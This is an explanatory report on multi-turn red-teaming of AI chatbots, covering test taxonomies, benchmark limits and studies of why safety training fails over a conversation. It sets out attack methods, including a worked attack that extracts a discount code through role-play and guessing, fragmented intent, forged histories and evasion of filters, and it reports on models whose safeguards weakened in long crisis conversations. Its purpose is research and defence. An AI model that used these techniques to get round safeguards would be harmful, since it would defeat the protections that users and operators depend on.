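# Multi-turn red-teaming of AI systems and the role of independent external testers

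## What red-teaming an AI system means

Red-teaming an AI system means trying to make it fail in order to find and fix its weaknesses. For example, a tester might try to get the system to give instructions for making a weapon, or get a customer-service bot to reveal a password. In multi-turn red-teaming, the tester does this over a whole conversation, using each reply to choose the next message. Most published safety scores come from a simpler procedure, in which a tester sends one prompt and scores the single reply. The tester may work for the company that built the system or for someone else, and much of the debate about red-teaming concerns that difference.

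### How a chatbot receives a conversation

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast quantities of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model keeps no record of the conversation between replies, so other software has to supply it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as "stateless", meaning that every request includes the full history. In the guide's example, the first request contains only a greeting and is 12 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments used to measure text length). A later request contains the greeting, the model's answer and a new question, and is 30 tokens long. A beta option now lets Anthropic's servers store the history, so the programmer sends only new messages.

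A model receives the tenth message of a conversation together with the nine before it and all the replies, including refusals and partial concessions. The same message sent on its own is a different input and may get a different answer. Anthropic notes that programmers can also write earlier replies themselves and attribute them to the model. This gives a tester with programming access an option that a website visitor lacks.

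Whoever runs the service usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that applies from the first turn and that users do not normally see.

### Models, products and safeguards

The model is the trained program alone. The product that people use combines one or more models with a system prompt, a user interface and, often, protective software. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harmful output or action. Developers put safeguards in both the model and the rest of the product, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by the stage at which developers apply them.

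During training, developers teach the model to refuse harmful requests. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has people rate the model's outputs and then adjusts the model towards outputs that rate well. The ratings can be inconsistent or incomplete, and training passes those faults on to the model. In adversarial training, developers write attacks and train the model to resist them, so they can also use a red team's successful attacks to train the next model.

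Companies add filters later, when they build the product. An input filter checks the user's message before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the model's reply before the user sees it. Bengio and colleagues consider every current technique flawed and expect a combination of several to work better. They report that attackers given ten tries at prompt injection (inputs designed to circumvent safeguards) still succeeded about half the time against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025.

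A test of the model and a test of the product can give different results. AI as Normal Technology's essay *AI safety is not a model property* argues against locating safety in the model alone, and compares trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on work at Microsoft, similarly describes red-teaming as an effort to go beyond model-level benchmarks by imitating real attacks on complete systems.

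### Red-teaming, benchmarks, evaluations and audits

NIST, the United States standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". This definition is broad enough to cover almost any safety test. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns regulators against using the term so broadly, because a rule that requires "red-teaming" without a shared definition leaves companies free to interpret it.

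Suppose an online shop runs a chat assistant on a model it rents from a developer. The shop writes a system prompt that contains a staff discount code and an instruction never to reveal it. It also installs an output filter that blocks any reply containing the code.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The shop could write 200 requests for the code, send each in a fresh conversation and count the leaks. It could run the same list after every update, or on a rival developer's model, and compare the numbers.

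A red-teamer starts with the goal of getting the code and has no list of requests to follow. She asks about a purchase, learns that there is a staff promotion, and pursues that. The assistant won't print the code, but when she guesses at it, the assistant tells her which guess is right. The filter lets the reply through because it doesn't contain the code. Nobody who wrote the 200 requests had thought of this. The developer couldn't have found it before releasing the model either, because the code and the filter didn't exist yet.

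A capability evaluation measures what a system can do, such as whether a shopping assistant can look up stock, work out a discounted price, or apply a code at the checkout. None of these abilities is a failure, although an assistant that can apply codes has more ways to go wrong than one that can only talk about them. The methods overlap with red-teaming. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists open benchmarks and closed teams of expert red-teamers as two ways to measure a model's capabilities. Red-teaming is a way of working, and evaluating capabilities is one purpose it can serve.

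An audit checks claims and practices against stated criteria. If the shop advertises that it tests the assistant after every update, an auditor will ask for the test records, read the configuration and interview staff. The audit might find that the shop skipped its last three tests, even though no code ever leaked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such audits for leading AI companies and includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition. Red-teamers can often work without that access.

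Writers disagree about which terms include the others. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses "evaluation" as the broad term for benchmarks, red-teaming and audits. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as the broad term. In their usage, evaluation measures the properties of a system or an organisation, verification confirms a particular claim, and an audit is an assessment that can involve both.

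Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is a real case similar to the shop assistant example. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. People cajoled the model over Slack, the office messaging service, into handing out numerous discount codes, and Anthropic reports that the model gave away some goods, including a tungsten cube.

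### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice to the Prussian army's tactical war games in the early nineteenth century. The name came later. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by the 1960s American military planners were using a "red team" to model the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a "blue team" to represent the United States. After intelligence failures in Iraq, the US Army created a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans.

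People in computer security then adopted the term. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* distinguishes red-teaming in that field from penetration testing, in which experts try to find holes in a computer system. A red team models a particular adversary and maps the system's weaknesses from that adversary's point of view. AI developers have borrowed from both traditions without agreeing on a meaning, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that people disagree even about whether to hyphenate the term. The practice has spread despite this disagreement. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), OpenAI has brought in outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

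Many later studies of conversational attacks refer back to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, published the same year. For this study, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), all at Anthropic, recruited 324 American crowdworkers to try to make an AI assistant behave badly in open-ended conversation. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from that reply. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four kinds, and the workers did not know which model they were attacking.

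RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew larger, according to an automatic harm score from a separate model that the team had trained on workers' choices. The other three kinds of model showed no such trend. The RLHF result should be read with caution, because those models had been trained to do well on the same score and the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. A less prominent finding bears more directly on conversation. One of the four kinds was an ordinary language model prompted with fourteen examples of helpful, honest and harmless dialogue. In the team's earlier work with fixed prompts, this prompting had made models noticeably less toxic, but it made almost no difference against live attackers. Ganguli and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that fixed prompts may be less adversarial than people who can answer back.

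The researchers also had trouble deciding what counted as a success. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations and gave their own ratings. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. A leaked discount code is easy to recognise, but it takes a chemist to judge whether a reply about explosives would help anyone. The team did not know whether its crowdworkers had that kind of expertise. "Who should red team and why?" is the first in the paper's closing list of open questions for the field.

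In August 2023, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence invited members of the public at DEF CON, a large annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, to attack language models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organisers' announcement, puts the attendance at 2,244. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, which reproduces part of the later report, counts more than 17,000 conversations over two and a half days. With about 165,000 messages in total, the average was just under ten per conversation, so these were mostly exchanges rather than single prompts. Mislove (2023), in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, wrote for the White House science office that the event had shown external red-teaming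 to be an effective way to identify new risks. The organisers were still analysing the results at the time, and the same office had helped to design the challenge.

### Why fixed prompts became the usual measure

Despite these beginnings in dialogue, safety reporting came to rely on lists of prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reports that staff at every major laboratory routinely assemble a set of adversarial prompts, score the replies for harm, compare the total with earlier versions' totals or a threshold, and publish it in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Academic work is similar. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, find that most safety evaluations send individual harmful prompts and treat each as a separate case. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks*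 (2025) likewise calls interactive tests underexplored.

Even research called red-teaming often works from a list of harmful requests. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from the main academic venues. Sixty-six reported their results as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a person or program judged successful. The papers reused AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, more than any other dataset.

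Cost explains part of this. Anthropic paid most of its crowdworkers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, or roughly $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation, not counting the cost of reviewing transcripts, and experts charge more. By contrast, anyone can send 520 stored prompts to a model in an afternoon and have a program mark the replies. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* relays advice to run a cheap benchmark first and keep expert red-teaming for models whose scores suggest dangerous capability.

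A list also allows next year's model to be given exactly the same tests as this year's, which is hard to do with a crowd. In the Anthropic study, about 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, and some workers were far better at it than others. The researchers checked that this had not distorted their main results, but a second crowd might well have found different things. Comparing results between laboratories also requires a common scoring method. Wan and colleagues note that two widely used benchmarks, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, each prescribe a single evaluator for that reason.

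A perfect score on a benchmark of ordinary size can be good evidence about common failures, but it is weak evidence about rare ones. Kaur calculates how much such a score should change the odds that a model produces harmful output at some rate *p* rather than at half that rate. If *n* independent prompts draw no harmful output, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ. With 520 prompts and a *p* of 1%, this factor is about 0.07, a fourteenfold reduction. With a *p* of 0.1%, it is 0.77, so the odds fall by less than a quarter.

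The calculation covers only sample size. Kaur separately requires that the test prompts resemble what the system will receive in use. A list of single prompts can meet that condition for users who ask one question and leave, but someone has to show that the score also holds for users who stay and press the point. The 2022 work with crowdworkers gave some reason to doubt that it does.

At a workshop in October 2024, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence objected that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Bringing in outsiders does not by itself solve this problem. The report on the DEF CON exercise described its own analysis as independent, but some of its authors were from Cohere and Google, two of the companies whose models were attacked. The rest of this report covers what sustained testing finds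 that single prompts miss, and who can be trusted to carry it out.

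## Single prompts, repeated attempts and conversations

When the shop's assistant refuses to reveal the discount code, a tester can send the same question in a new chat, reword it in light of the refusal and send that in a new chat, or keep pressing for the code in the same chat. All three approaches take more than one message, but they differ in what the tester has learned and what the assistant receives.

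### Five kinds of test

To state the differences exactly, let *h* be the history of a conversation, which consists of the system prompt and every message and reply so far. The tester chooses each message using a policy *A*(message | *h*, notes), which can depend on the history and on notes from other conversations. The new message is added to the history, and the target generates a reply with probability *M*(reply | *h*). After *T* turns (the horizon), a judge *J* examines the final history and returns 1 if the target failed and 0 if it didn't. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 multi-turn attack methods, uses a more elaborate scheme with the same three roles.

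A turn here is one message and the reply to it, as in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable chatbot behaviour. Salmani and Lewis instead number messages and replies separately, so their conversations of "depth 101" contain 51 replies from the target.

In a test with a fixed single prompt, *T* is 1 and the tester writes the message before the test begins, so *A* doesn't depend on the history or the notes. The shop's 200 listed requests for the code were each a test of this kind.

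Resampling repeats the same prompt in fresh conversations, increasing only the number of conversations, *K*. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails nine times may work on the tenth. The tester doesn't use anything from the earlier tries, and the target receives nothing from them.

In refinement, the tester studies each reply, rewrites the prompt and sends it in a new conversation. The tester adds to her notes after each attempt, but the target always starts from the same system prompt. The tester can also be a language model. Salmani and Lewis distinguish automated methods that revise one prompt step by step from methods that develop several candidates at once and discard the weaker ones.

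In an adaptive conversation, both sides carry the history. The tester's next message depends on *h*, and so does the target's next reply.

A long session or campaign adds tools, files or several accounts. The history then includes the contents of uploaded documents and the results of the target's own actions. The tester may also run several histories side by side and use information from one in another. She might learn the format of staff codes through one account and the name of the current promotion through another, then work out the code herself. Neither conversation contains a leak on its own, so the judge has to examine them together.

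| Test | Conversations and turns | Tester's message depends on | Target's reply depends on | Judge examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed single prompt | One, *T* = 1 | Nothing from the target | System prompt and message | The reply |
| Resampling | *K*, each with *T* = 1 | Nothing from the target | System prompt and message | Each reply |
| Refinement | *K*, each with *T* = 1 | Notes on earlier replies | System prompt and message | Each reply |
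| Adaptive conversation | One, *T* > 1 | *h*, and any notes | *h* | The final history |
| Session or campaign | One or more, often with large *T* | Every history, and notes | Its own *h*, with files and tool results | All histories and actions |

Refinement and conversation are easy to confuse because the tester adapts in both. If an attack works on the tenth message of a conversation, the tester may have learned how to phrase the request, or the nine earlier turns may have changed how the target responds. Ten rounds of refinement give the tester a similar chance to learn, but the target sees each attempt without the earlier ones. A study that compares a ten-turn conversation with one fixed prompt cannot separate the effect of the tester's learning from the effect of the earlier turns on the target.

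Li and colleagues define "multi-turn" more broadly. They require at least two queries with their replies, or several coordinated conversations. They therefore include a method that grows and prunes a tree of candidate prompts, which belongs under refinement in the table. Independent, uncoordinated prompts don't qualify. Even with written definitions, their two reviewers initially classified only 40 of the 45 methods the same way. One recurring disagreement was over whether the attacker revised its strategy during the attack or prepared everything beforehand.

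### Why a conversation might weaken the target

*SafeMT* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, offers three hypotheses for failures in dialogue. Safety training may lose its effect as a conversation goes on, a user may split a harmful request into parts that look harmless, and early cooperative replies may lead to more cooperation later. Other researchers add a fourth, which concerns the filters around the model. The evidence for the four is uneven.

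#### Intent spread over several messages

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give the idea of spread intent a formal definition. Suppose a filter assigns each turn *t*ᵢ a risk score *g*(*t*ᵢ) between 0 and 1 and blocks any turn that reaches a threshold *τ*. A session fits their definition if it meets three conditions:

- the session as a whole breaks the policy;
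- every turn looks acceptable alone, so that max *g*(*t*ᵢ) < *τ*;
- a second score *G*, which also takes the earlier turns into account, reaches its own threshold *θ* at some point.

The third condition requires the evidence of harm to be in the conversation history. If a user's purpose never shows there, no filter could infer it, and the session falls outside the definition.

The most direct evidence that splitting up a harmful request makes models less likely to refuse it comes from single prompts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful requests stated outright with the same requests broken into fragments. The average safety score of 15 models fell from 100% for the outright requests to between 52% and 60% for the fragmented ones. The models could accurately assemble harmless requests from fragments, so the researchers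 concluded that they often worked out the harmful aim and failed to refuse it. The experiment shows a weakness that a conversation could also exploit.

An experiment with actual dialogues suggests the opposite. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) put real cybersecurity questions from a public forum to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For 75 of the questions, they compared asking directly with working towards the same help in stages, from an explanation to a limited demonstration. The models complied fully in 74.2% of cases when asked directly and in 57.2% after the staged dialogue. Compliance fell in six of the eight models and rose in two.

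The two results are compatible because the staged dialogues kept the original question visible, which did little to hide its purpose. Some replies suggest that the models used that information. Of 105 replies that changed from compliance to refusal, 57 referred to the earlier dialogue, compared with 14 of the 298 that stayed compliant. Spreading a request over several turns doesn't automatically make a model more likely to comply, and the longer record can give it more grounds for refusing.

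#### Consistency with earlier replies

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model tends to repeat its earlier decisions. They placed two forged replies before each of 50 questions whose purpose was ambiguous. The replies either accepted or refused an earlier copy of the question. Across the eight models, compliance was 75.3% with no history, 81.0% after forged acceptances and 57.8% after forged refusals.

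This is good evidence that earlier replies influence later ones, since the final question was identical in all three conditions. A control experiment with 20 questions found an effect even when the earlier acceptances were of an unrelated task. Compliance was 42% after refusals, 68% after acceptances of an unrelated task and 77% after acceptances of the same task.

The effect runs in both directions, however. Refusals lowered compliance by 17.5 points, while acceptances raised it by less than 6. A conversation that begins with a refusal may therefore be harder for an attacker than a fresh start. Resampling and refinement discard the refusal, so they can make a target look weaker than a conversation does. A model might reasonably answer the questions tested, so higher compliance here does not necessarily mean more harm. The effect may differ in size for requests that models nearly always refuse.

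#### Long context and fading instructions

Another common explanation is that instructions and safety training have less effect as more text follows them. In a small example from *Drift No More?* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to keep to a word limit while later messages pulled its style in other directions. It broke the limit in turns two and three, then complied again in turn four after a reminder. The recovery fits the explanation well, but keeping to a word limit is much simpler than refusing a request, and GPT-4.1 kept to the limit throughout the same exchange.

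Input length alone has no consistent effect on refusals. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks and padded the input with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but only by half according to the results section. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout. Some of the models also became much worse at harmless tasks, which makes the refusal figures hard to interpret, because a model that has lost track of its task may decline it for reasons unrelated to safety.

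As a control for the same question, Fu and colleagues placed a harmful request, stated in full, inside a text of 64,000 tokens. The average safety score was still 95%, although one model, Gemini 3 Flash, fell to 55%. For most of these models, a long input alone did little to reduce safety when the request was explicit.

Padding is a poor substitute for a conversation because it contains no arguing. Salmani and Lewis had a model play a persistent user, and the target's rate of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 15–44% at the 51st. Meanwhile, a safety classifier rated a growing share of the simulated user's messages as safe, so increasingly blunt requests don't explain the decline, but something in the accumulated history may. A mild message can also continue a harmful request that an earlier one made explicit. Salmani and Lewis say they cannot tell from their experiment whether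 length, repetition or the target's own concessions caused the decline.

#### Changes inside the model

Some researchers look for the cause in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that activations move away from features associated with refusal as a conversation proceeds. Related work examines persona drift, in which a model gradually departs from the character its developer gave it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier research that found significant drift within eight rounds when copies of Llama 2 talked to each other.

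*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured this drift in three open models. The researchers found a direction in the activations that separates the usual helpful assistant from other characters, and tracked each model's position along it in conversations of up to 15 turns with a simulated user. The models stayed close to the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, even though the simulated user was not attacking them.

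In further tests, the further the first turn had moved a model from the assistant end, the more often it answered a harmful question in the second (the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52). The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Drift therefore did not simply build up with each turn, and a change of subject might bring a model back quickly. But people rarely send the messages that cause the most drift, such as intimate disclosures, without some conversation leading up to them.

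#### Filters that check one message at a time

The last explanation concerns the filter rather than the model. If a filter checks each message separately, a request spread over several messages can pass it by design. Li and colleagues distinguish three scopes of monitoring: the current turn, the whole session, and several linked sessions. Even a filter that monitors the whole session cannot detect a campaign spread across several accounts.

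*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems of filters at Anthropic. The older one checked users' inputs and the model's outputs separately, and the newer one judged each output together with the conversation that produced it. Red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system in 695,000 queries and 2 in the newer one in 226,000, which is less than half the rate. That difference could be luck, since at the older rate one would expect only about four in 226,000 queries. But a later version, which also judged outputs in context, had 5 in 569,000 queries, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Each new version also differed in other ways, including the model that the filters protected.

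Cunningham and colleagues' result concerns the link between a question and its answer. It supports giving filters more context, but it does not measure how much an attacker gains from ten turns instead of one. A classifier that sees the whole conversation can also still judge it poorly. Mishra and colleagues gave complete transcripts to two ready-made safety classifiers and measured how often each ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one, where 50% is chance. On 972 conversations with three user messages each, Qwen3Guard scored 99.7% and Llama Guard 3 only 69.5%. The equal lengths were important because in an older dataset every gradual attack had three user messages and every comparison case had one, so a program could get a perfect score by counting messages.

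### Cases at the edge of the definition

If a tester writes an imaginary dialogue and pastes it into one message, the test is still single-turn, because *T* is 1 and the target wrote none of the dialogue. Li and colleagues exclude such prompts from their review for a similar reason.

Forged replies submitted through a programming interface are a harder case. The model receives them in the same form as real ones. Such a test can measure *M*(reply | *h*) accurately for a history the tester has chosen. It leaves out how likely a real conversation would be to arrive there. The overall chance of failure on the final turn combines both:

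P(failure) = Σₕ P(the conversation reaches *h*) × P(failure | *h*)

Yang and colleagues' experiment with forged replies measures the second factor. One of their examples shows why the first factor also matters. MiniMax M2.5 refused a high-risk question when asked directly, but answered it after two forged acceptances. In a real conversation, someone would have had to get those acceptances from a model inclined to refuse. Forged histories are therefore useful for finding causes, but they can overstate or understate what an attacker could achieve.

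In a scripted dialogue, the target's replies are real and stay in the history, but the tester writes every message in advance, so *A* depends only on the turn number. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) used this method on each model it tested. Li and colleagues count fixed scripts as multi-turn attacks. The stricter definition used here requires the tester to adapt, so a script counts as a conversation test but not a full multi-turn test.

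A target that withstands a scripted attack may still fail against a person who can adapt to its replies. A script is easy to repeat on another model, but if the target refuses in turn two, the message in turn three may refer to an answer that doesn't exist. A skilled tester would change course. With the same number of turns, the best adaptive policy can never do worse than the best script, because following the script is one of its options.

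*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* also departs from the notation in how it scores replies. Its classifier saw the user's latest message, the reply and a description of the scenario, but not the conversation history. The researchers left out the history so that earlier replies would not affect the scores of later ones. As a result, the classifier cannot detect harm that emerges only over several turns.

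### Long conversations without an attack

The remaining hard case is a distressed person who talks to a chatbot for weeks without trying to make it fail. This isn't red-teaming, because red-teaming has to be deliberate. The notation still applies, with the person's ordinary habits as the policy *A*, and the target can fail in the same way.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), published after cases in which people had used ChatGPT during acute crises, acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of ChatGPT correctly suggesting a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, then giving an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages. The statement is useful evidence because OpenAI can study far more long conversations than any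 outsider. However, OpenAI did not give a failure rate or say how long a conversation runs before the safeguards begin to weaken.

Outside research supports the concern but doesn't establish how common such failures are. *EUDAIMONIA* collected real ChatGPT conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply broke no requirement but a later one did. These cases show that the pattern occurs within a few turns of ordinary use, but they can't be used to estimate its frequency because they were selected for it. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) used simulated patients whose condition gradually worsened, and locates the danger in dependence that builds up through long comforting exchanges, with no single obvious violation. *AI Psychosis* (2026) likewise describes how replies that look harmless one by one can reinforce delusional language over time. Its experiments also found that the system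 can avoid this by responding to warning signs during the conversation.

Safety performance does not always decline as conversations get longer. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested a safety system built for mental-health conversations and found no significant difference in performance between conversations of up to 10 turns and those of 11 to 18. This result does not show what happens after hundreds of messages, and the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. The study also shows that it is hard to judge when a conversation becomes risky. Where at least two clinical annotators agreed that a conversation had become risky, they placed the start of the risk at the same turn in only 61.3% of cases.

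OpenAI has since reported improvements. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, a follow-up from the next week, announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* later relayed the company's figure of more than 95% reliability in longer, difficult conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These figures must come from different tests, since a rate above 95% can't rise by half. The May announcement described its cases as deliberately challenging but did not give the rates before and after, so it is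 unclear how often the model still fails.

With the same update, ChatGPT began keeping short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations in rare cases that suggest a serious risk of self-harm or violence. It keeps them for a limited time and uses them in later conversations. Resampling and refinement both assume that the target receives nothing from earlier tries. For these subjects, a tester who opens a new chat from the same account can no longer assume this.

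## How a multi-turn test is run

A tester begins by deciding which attacker to imitate. For the shop's assistant, this could be a customer who wants the staff discount code, has only the chat window on the website and will spend a few minutes trying. If the tester instead imitated someone with programming access who can forge the assistant's earlier replies, the shop would learn little from a successful attack about what its customers can do.

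### Decisions before the first message

The tester then needs a list of goals and a rule for recognising success. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends writing both before testing starts, because otherwise two reviewers can read the same conversation and disagree about whether anything went wrong. The paper describes the practice of Scale AI, which sells red-teaming to AI developers.

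Scale AI's graders first score what the user asked for without looking at the reply, because the reply would affect how malicious the request seems. They then score how much the reply helped, based on what the user would still have to supply. The two scores together determine the severity. For example, a working scanner for security holes is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target. If three partial answers add up to a working tool, the graders treat them as the complete tool.

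Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. The shop's test needs a similar check, because an assistant that refused to discuss discounts with anyone would pass a test that only checked whether it revealed the code.

The choice of goals limits what a test can find. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that AI companies rarely explain how they decide what counts as harmful. There is a precedent in social media, where companies that initially relied on their own employees to spot harmful content often underestimated the harm to women and minorities.

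Next, the tester records the target's exact version, system prompt, tools, filters and temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are). If the product carries information over from earlier chats, each attempt may need a fresh account. The tester also sets a budget and a stopping rule, such as five turns per conversation and twenty conversations per goal. More attempts usually produce more successes, so a result means little unless the tester reports the budget with it.

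### The automated loop

A person can do the rest by hand. In an automated test, one language model writes the attacks and another usually acts as the judge:

```
history = [system prompt]
notes   = []
for turn = 1 to 5:
    message = attacker(goal, visible part of history, notes)
    reply   = target(history + message)
    history = history + message + reply
    if judge(goal, history) == 1:
        stop and record a failure at this turn
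    notes   = notes + what the reply revealed
record no failure within 5 turns
```

Suppose the shop runs this loop and tells the judge to return 1 if the customer ends up knowing the code. In turn one, the attacking model asks about current offers, and the assistant mentions a summer promotion for staff. In turn two, the attacking model asks for the code, and the assistant refuses. In turn three, it tries role-play, posing as a new employee. The assistant refuses again but explains that staff codes combine the promotion's name with a number. In turn four, the attacking model guesses a code, and the assistant tells it the number is wrong. In turn five, it guesses correctly, the assistant confirms the code, and the loop records a failure.

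With a limit of four turns, the same conversation would have counted as a pass. A judge that only searched the replies for the code would also have passed it, because the assistant never printed the code.

A single failure shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is, so the shop repeats the run twenty times with the same settings. If the assistant gives the code away in six of them, the shop should report six failures in twenty conversations of up to five turns, and keep the transcripts.

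The shop might then forbid the assistant to comment on guesses. To check the repair, the shop can first replay the five messages that worked. A replay can't adapt to the assistant's new replies, so the shop also has to run the loop again, with the same budget as before, to see whether the attacking model finds another attack that works.

### Scale AI's study of human attackers

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) used human attackers because few automated attacks at the time worked over several turns. It tested four defences, all applied to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, on 240 harmful behaviours from the HarmBench benchmark. Experienced red-teamers tried to elicit these behaviours through an ordinary chat window. They could choose between three temperature settings but could not see inside the model or edit its earlier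 replies.

The first tester had up to 30 minutes for each behaviour. If that attempt succeeded only in part, a second tester tried without seeing the first one's work. A reviewer checked each claimed success. When the reviewer rejected one, a third tester tried and a second reviewer checked the result. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then screened whatever the reviewers had approved.

Human attackers succeeded more often than each of the six automated attacks in the comparison, on every defence. On the three open-source defences, the human success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the automated attacks' combined score, which counted a behaviour as broken if any of the six succeeded. On the fourth, Cygnet, people succeeded with 70.4% of behaviours, whereas its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks in their own tests. Successful human attacks took an average of 12.6 to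 17.3 minutes, depending on the defence.

In a second experiment, the testers tried to recover biological knowledge that researchers had attempted to remove from a model. The testers had no technical training in biosecurity and found 30 minutes per question too short, so Li and colleagues at Scale AI removed the time limit. The testers worked for 240 hours in total. On 43 questions, they outscored the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 points.

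About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. Nobody asked the testers to try a single message first, so some of those attacks might also have worked in one turn. The human and automated attacks differed in other ways too. Up to three people tested each behaviour, with no limit on the number of messages, while the programs had only one turn. Some of the programs could use the model's internal numbers, which the testers could not. Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison and suggest limiting people to one turn in a future experiment.

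The study shows that a near-zero score against the automated attacks of the time was poor evidence that a defence would resist human attackers. The two kinds of test also ranked some defences differently. Cygnet held up better than another defence, RR, against automated attacks, but human attackers broke Cygnet more often than RR.

Scale AI published the successful attacks as a dataset of 537 conversations containing 2,912 prompts, after removing the models' replies and other sensitive material. The company still uses single prompts for some comparisons. Oathout and colleagues report that in September 2026 it sent 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse to six models. The worst, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), gave a harmful reply to 44% of them, and the best two did so for fewer than 1%. Given the 2024 study, this result doesn't establish that those two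 would do as well against a patient person. Scale AI now also recommends testing models as coding agents that write and run programs, with security experts judging what they build.

### Automated attackers and repetition

Researchers have since automated conversational attacks. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) found that models were on average 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English than after the first. In other languages, they found up to 195% more vulnerabilities than with single prompts in English. These are relative increases, so a model that rarely failed at first could still fail rarely after five turns.

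It is still unclear whether people or programs attack better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that beginners, or people resubmitting the same attack, may supply most of the entries in an open competition, which would make human attackers look weak on average. Programs often make many times more attempts than people do, so a program with a low success rate per attempt can still find more failures per hour.

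Programs trained to attack can also become repetitive. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other in three separate runs. The attacker's reward depended only on success. To measure variety, Tava converted each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated the average distance *d* between attacks on the same goal *b*. The share of the original variety left after *u* rounds of attacker training is

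ADR(*u*) = Σ_b d_b(*u*) / Σ_b d_b(0)

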